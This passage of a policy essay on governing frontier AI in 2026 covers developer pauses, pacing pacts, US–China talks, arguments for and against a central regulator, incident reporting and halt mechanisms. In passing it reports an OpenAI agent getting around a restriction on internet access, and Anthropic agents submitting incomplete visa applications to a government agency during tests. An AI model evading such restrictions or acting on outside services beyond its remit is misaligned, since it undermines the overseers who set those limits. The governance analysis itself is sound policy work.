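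The doubling times mostly come from tests with clear right answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they greatly overstate what AI systems do in real research. He points to OpenAI's records of internal work, where the length of tasks that AI reliably completed grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If the true doubling time were a year, a year of talks would span one doubling instead of three.

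There is more time to set limits on use. The benefits agency loses a tenth of its caseworkers each year, so it would lose five of its 50 during a year of talks. Ordinary lawmaking can keep up with that. Countries have much less time to agree to slow development, so it makes little sense to delay limits on use until they have reached that agreement.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This is the expected behaviour in a weakest-link effort, since a company that stops alone achieves little when a rival is just as advanced.

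Both leading developers stopped some of their work after the summer's break-ins. In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access in September, the company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and shelved a model planned for October.

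Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the August lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that AI developers, unlike drivers, had no formal agreement to hold back. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Each company had paused to repair faults in its own systems, so the pauses don't show what either would do if stopping meant falling behind.

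In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it did not ask anyone to pause.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted that Amodei was right. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed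 a slower pace. But only the first step, which a company can take without its rivals, received a firm commitment.

METR had already begun such work at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, one of the slow indicators that outsiders normally can't measure. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's report, describes unprecedented access to internal data. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

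Amodei's second step soon faced a challenge under competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Linford (2026) reports in *AI's pacing pact meets its first antitrust test* that within a week four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Whatever the merits of the case, it shows why developers may need a government's permission even for voluntary restraint. Ostrom's seventh principle, that the state recognises users' right to make rules, applies here almost literally.

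Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei, in a later essay, called for legislation with at least five elements and opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Amodei was in effect asking for shared rules that leave several centres free to add their own. Zvi doubts the strategy behind this, because a company that races to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

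### What governments did in 2026

The US government first tried a voluntary agreement, a one-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, a team to check that they work, outside audits and risk reviews. These promises concern how companies manage their models rather than how fast they build them, and no law enforces them. The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

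Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult the public, religious groups and AI companies. The Force told developers to report incidents at about the time of its first meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Force has 120 days to report to the president, which puts its recommendations in early 2027.

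The Force has a single head, but it is not a single owner, because its reported tasks are to coordinate agencies and recommend changes and don't include licensing or stopping a training run. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise its investigations and liaise with Clayton's, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, another post that coordinates agencies without owning their work. In Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan complains that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A president can easily abolish such a body, as the British government did with its committee on emergencies in 2019.

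In late September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, but they couldn't agree on what to call the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes Washington's statement about "Super Intelligence" and Beijing's about "AI". It was also unclear what they would report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who would answer the line.

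Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum safety rules but gives no details. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

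Keeping people in military decisions is a good subject for the promise because it is a weakest-link effort between rivals. But an army could comply by having a person approve whatever the system recommends, and neither government has said how it would check the other. Three days before the summit, the United States also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. This may slow Chinese developers, but it gives Beijing a reason to distrust an American proposal to slow down together.

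The European Commission has more formal power than any of these arrangements. It can fine developers and require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but it can't stop the same company from training a model in Texas for its own use. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which cover decisions about public benefits and require human oversight, come closest to limiting use in one sector. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules until December 2027.

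Voluntary promises came quickly in 2026 (the accord followed Amodei's essay by 17 days), but binding rules came slowly or not at all. None of the American or Chinese commitments sets a limit at which a developer would have to stop.

### Six considerations for and against centralising

People already disagreed about whether the world needs one body to govern AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, from trade, where one organisation dominates, to the environment, where hundreds of treaties overlap. Of six considerations, they count two in favour of centralisation and two against, and say that the other two depend on how the institution is designed.

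A strong central body has political power that can extend to subjects outside its mandate. Environmental negotiators, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Separate treaties, by contrast, can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged factories to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which heat the climate, and its members did not agree to phase these down until 2016.

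A single body would also be more efficient. Every organisation that deals with AI has to compete for the same scarce experts, and a poor country or a small charity can't send people to every meeting. If only companies can afford to attend, they have more influence over the result.

One argument against centralising is that it can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the round of talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult, because a few countries hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. They also worry that a central body may be unable to adapt when the problem changes. If it fails, everything that depends on it fails too, whereas a decentralised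 system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. But regulators that all rely on the same AI models could fail together.

The other argument against centralising is that a body with strict rules may lose the powerful countries it most needs, while one that admits everybody may have to weaken its rules. Negotiators gave the Paris Agreement few legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. One president joined that way, and a later one withdrew. VOA reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a strict world body would probably start without the leading country in AI.

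A central body might reduce forum shopping, in which countries or companies take an issue to whichever organisation suits them, but that depends on its design. Rich countries moved the protection of patents and copyrights from one United Nations body to another and then to the WTO, over the objections of poorer ones. But campaigners against landmines also left a deadlocked forum and got a treaty elsewhere, so closing off the alternatives can also protect a forum that works badly.

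Coordination also depends on the design. A central body makes conflicting mandates less likely, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one. Many regional and sectoral trade agreements gradually came together in the WTO, though this took decades. If coordination on AI took that long, people could have little left to decide by the time it was in place.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies coordinate, fill gaps, or contradict each other. By those measures, the results in late 2026 are mixed at best. Reporting rules differ from place to place, the United States and China have a channel but no common definition of an incident, and no body checks whether the benefits agency could still operate without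 AI.

The paper lists considerations without offering a way to weigh them, and its examples are chosen to illustrate each point. Its best case for a central body, the WTO, has also become weaker. In December 2019 the WTO's appeal body lost the ability to hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. One powerful member was able to disable the central part of an institution that Cihon and colleagues present as formidable.

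### Proposals for one body, and for none

OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that the world would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable AI. The new agency would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how the systems are used, while individual countries would decide other questions about AI. The IAEA's record shows the limits of inspection. It reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 2003, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

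Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in a 2023 paper, proposing a multinational laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and a ban on such work everywhere else. This would remove the race between developers, but it would also put the most powerful technology in a single institution, with no outside laboratory able to check its work.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement the same year. An international organisation would certify countries that regulated AI properly, and member countries would refuse to trade in AI-related goods and chips with the rest. Like the Montreal Protocol, this would give each country more reason to join as others joined. It might bring in small countries, but chip restrictions have not persuaded China to accept American rules.

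Some writers think a central body is unnecessary. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. He found that these bodies agreed on the goals of AI rules, such as accountability and data protection, but chose different methods. He argues that this arrangement is resilient because it does not depend on a single point of coordination.

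These documents are good evidence of common aims, but sharing an aim doesn't stop anybody from training a model. The bodies may not have arrived at these aims independently, since Turbov reports that the G20 endorsed the OECD's principles and that national strategies refer to them. Most of the subjects they agree on concern particular uses of AI, where countries can act separately. An agreement to slow development everywhere would be a much harder test of whether they can act together.

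Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want a federal system in which people, companies, governments and AI systems act as checks on each other. They build it on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, and leave authoritarian states for others to study. Their design could help keep the benefits agency accountable, but it does not cover China.

### What one owner would put at risk

A single owner would be an obvious target for capture, in which companies come to control the body that regulates them, because they would have to win over only one set of officials. Cihon and colleagues point out that many bodies can be captured too, since large companies can afford to lobby all of them. But if companies capture one body among several, the others can still object.

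Concentration of power is harder to guard against. A body that can stop every developer can also let a favoured one continue. If it holds the only advanced models, it may need fewer people to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about states in general. Courts and elections are the usual remedies, but no world court or electorate has authority over such a body.

A single owner may also be wrong. South Africa's government was wrong about AIDS, and a province and a court corrected it. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good". If he is mistaken, an American owner of the problem could apply the mistake everywhere, whereas California and New York can keep their own laws unless Congress overrides them.

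Slowness is the weakest of the usual objections to a single owner, once that owner exists. In 2008, governments that already had the authority guaranteed bank deposits within weeks. Creating a new authority over countries that don't want one takes years.

All four dangers are greater for a body that can give orders than for one that collects evidence, so it makes sense to give the two jobs to different bodies. A mixed design would have many watchers, one place to pool their evidence, triggers agreed in advance, and only a few bodies able to halt a system.

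### Many watchers and one pool

Watchers need a legal right to see the evidence, and income that doesn't depend on the developers they watch. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that access is not enough if the public can't see why METR reached its conclusions. Organisations that use AI also need watchers, such as public auditors who do part of their checking without AI.

A pool of reports needs a common definition of what to report, and it needs measurements and near misses rather than each watcher's opinion that all is well. The US government is building part of such a pool. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a process for developers to report incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says the task force is considering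 making reports compulsory, partly because Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

An incident register would still miss the slow change at the benefits agency, where nothing has gone wrong. Somebody would have to ask for regular figures on staff and skills and look for threats outside everyone's mandate. The pool is best suited to both tasks because its staff can see what nobody has reported.

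People also have to trust the pool enough to use it. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator pays for the scheme and generally doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. Foreign governments, and employees who want to report their own company, may be less willing to trust an AI reporting system run by a defence official. Several governments could each keep a pool and exchange the underlying data. This would also limit the damage from a leak, though each exchange creates another chance of one.

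### Agreed triggers

Triggers save time because the parties negotiate before the warning. Suppose a capability doubles every four months. If governments need a year after a warning to agree on what to do, the capability will have grown eightfold by then. If they have already agreed and need only a month to confirm the measurement, it will have grown by about a fifth.

In November Pachocki proposed that leading developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could monitor their models well enough, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. The article gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity in its usual sense is never below 1, so these figures must use some other scale, and developers would have to agree on which one to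 use.

No developer has accepted a threshold, and Pachocki did not propose an initial one. He also concedes that newer reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a developer could keep to the limit and still build a more dangerous model. Rivals would also want an outside audit, since each company calculates its own score.

An agreed number could reduce the uncertainty that made players fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, because everyone would at least know where they had promised to stop. But like the 1.5°C warming target, it would need a penalty for exceeding it. A trigger can also fail because it measures the wrong thing, as the official measure of credit growth did for bank supervisors.

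For limits on use, a permanent minimum is safer than an alarm. If the benefits agency had to keep enough caseworkers to handle 60 per cent of its claims, it would reach that minimum after about five years and have to start hiring, without anyone having to show that the AI system was dangerous. Some countries took the same approach with banks when they began requiring a capital buffer in normal times.

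### Few bodies able to halt

When several bodies can order a halt, the mistakes they make depend on how many there are and how many must agree. Suppose each body judges independently, calling for a halt 90 per cent of the time when one is needed and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't.

| Who can order a halt | Chance of a halt when needed | Chance of a halt when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 90% | 10% |
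| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of three together | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three together | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two out of three bodies to agree works better on both counts than relying on one. The advantage disappears if all three rely on the same model and always agree, so they need different people and methods to interpret the evidence.

Inside one country, a legislature could give this power to several bodies, such as a regulator, a security agency and a court. The law would have to cover models still in training. It should also make a halt expire after a fixed time unless somebody renews it, so that a mistaken order doesn't last for years. And it should set out what a developer must show before it can restart. In the United States this would take an act of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but Trump can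 veto their bills.

An agreement between two governments could cover nearly all the developers of the most capable models, because those developers are in the United States or China and each government could bind its own. If each government has a 0.95 probability of keeping to a limit, the probability that both do is 0.90, compared with 0.66 for eight companies acting separately. If the individual probability is 0.8, the figures are 0.64 and 0.17. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of relying on governments, because a government that changes its mind releases all its developers at once, and developers in a third country may catch up.

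The two governments would also have to check each other's large data centres, since neither would trust the other's promises for long. So far they have agreed only to talk and to report incidents. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Without one, a halt in either country would last roughly until the other country's developers caught up.
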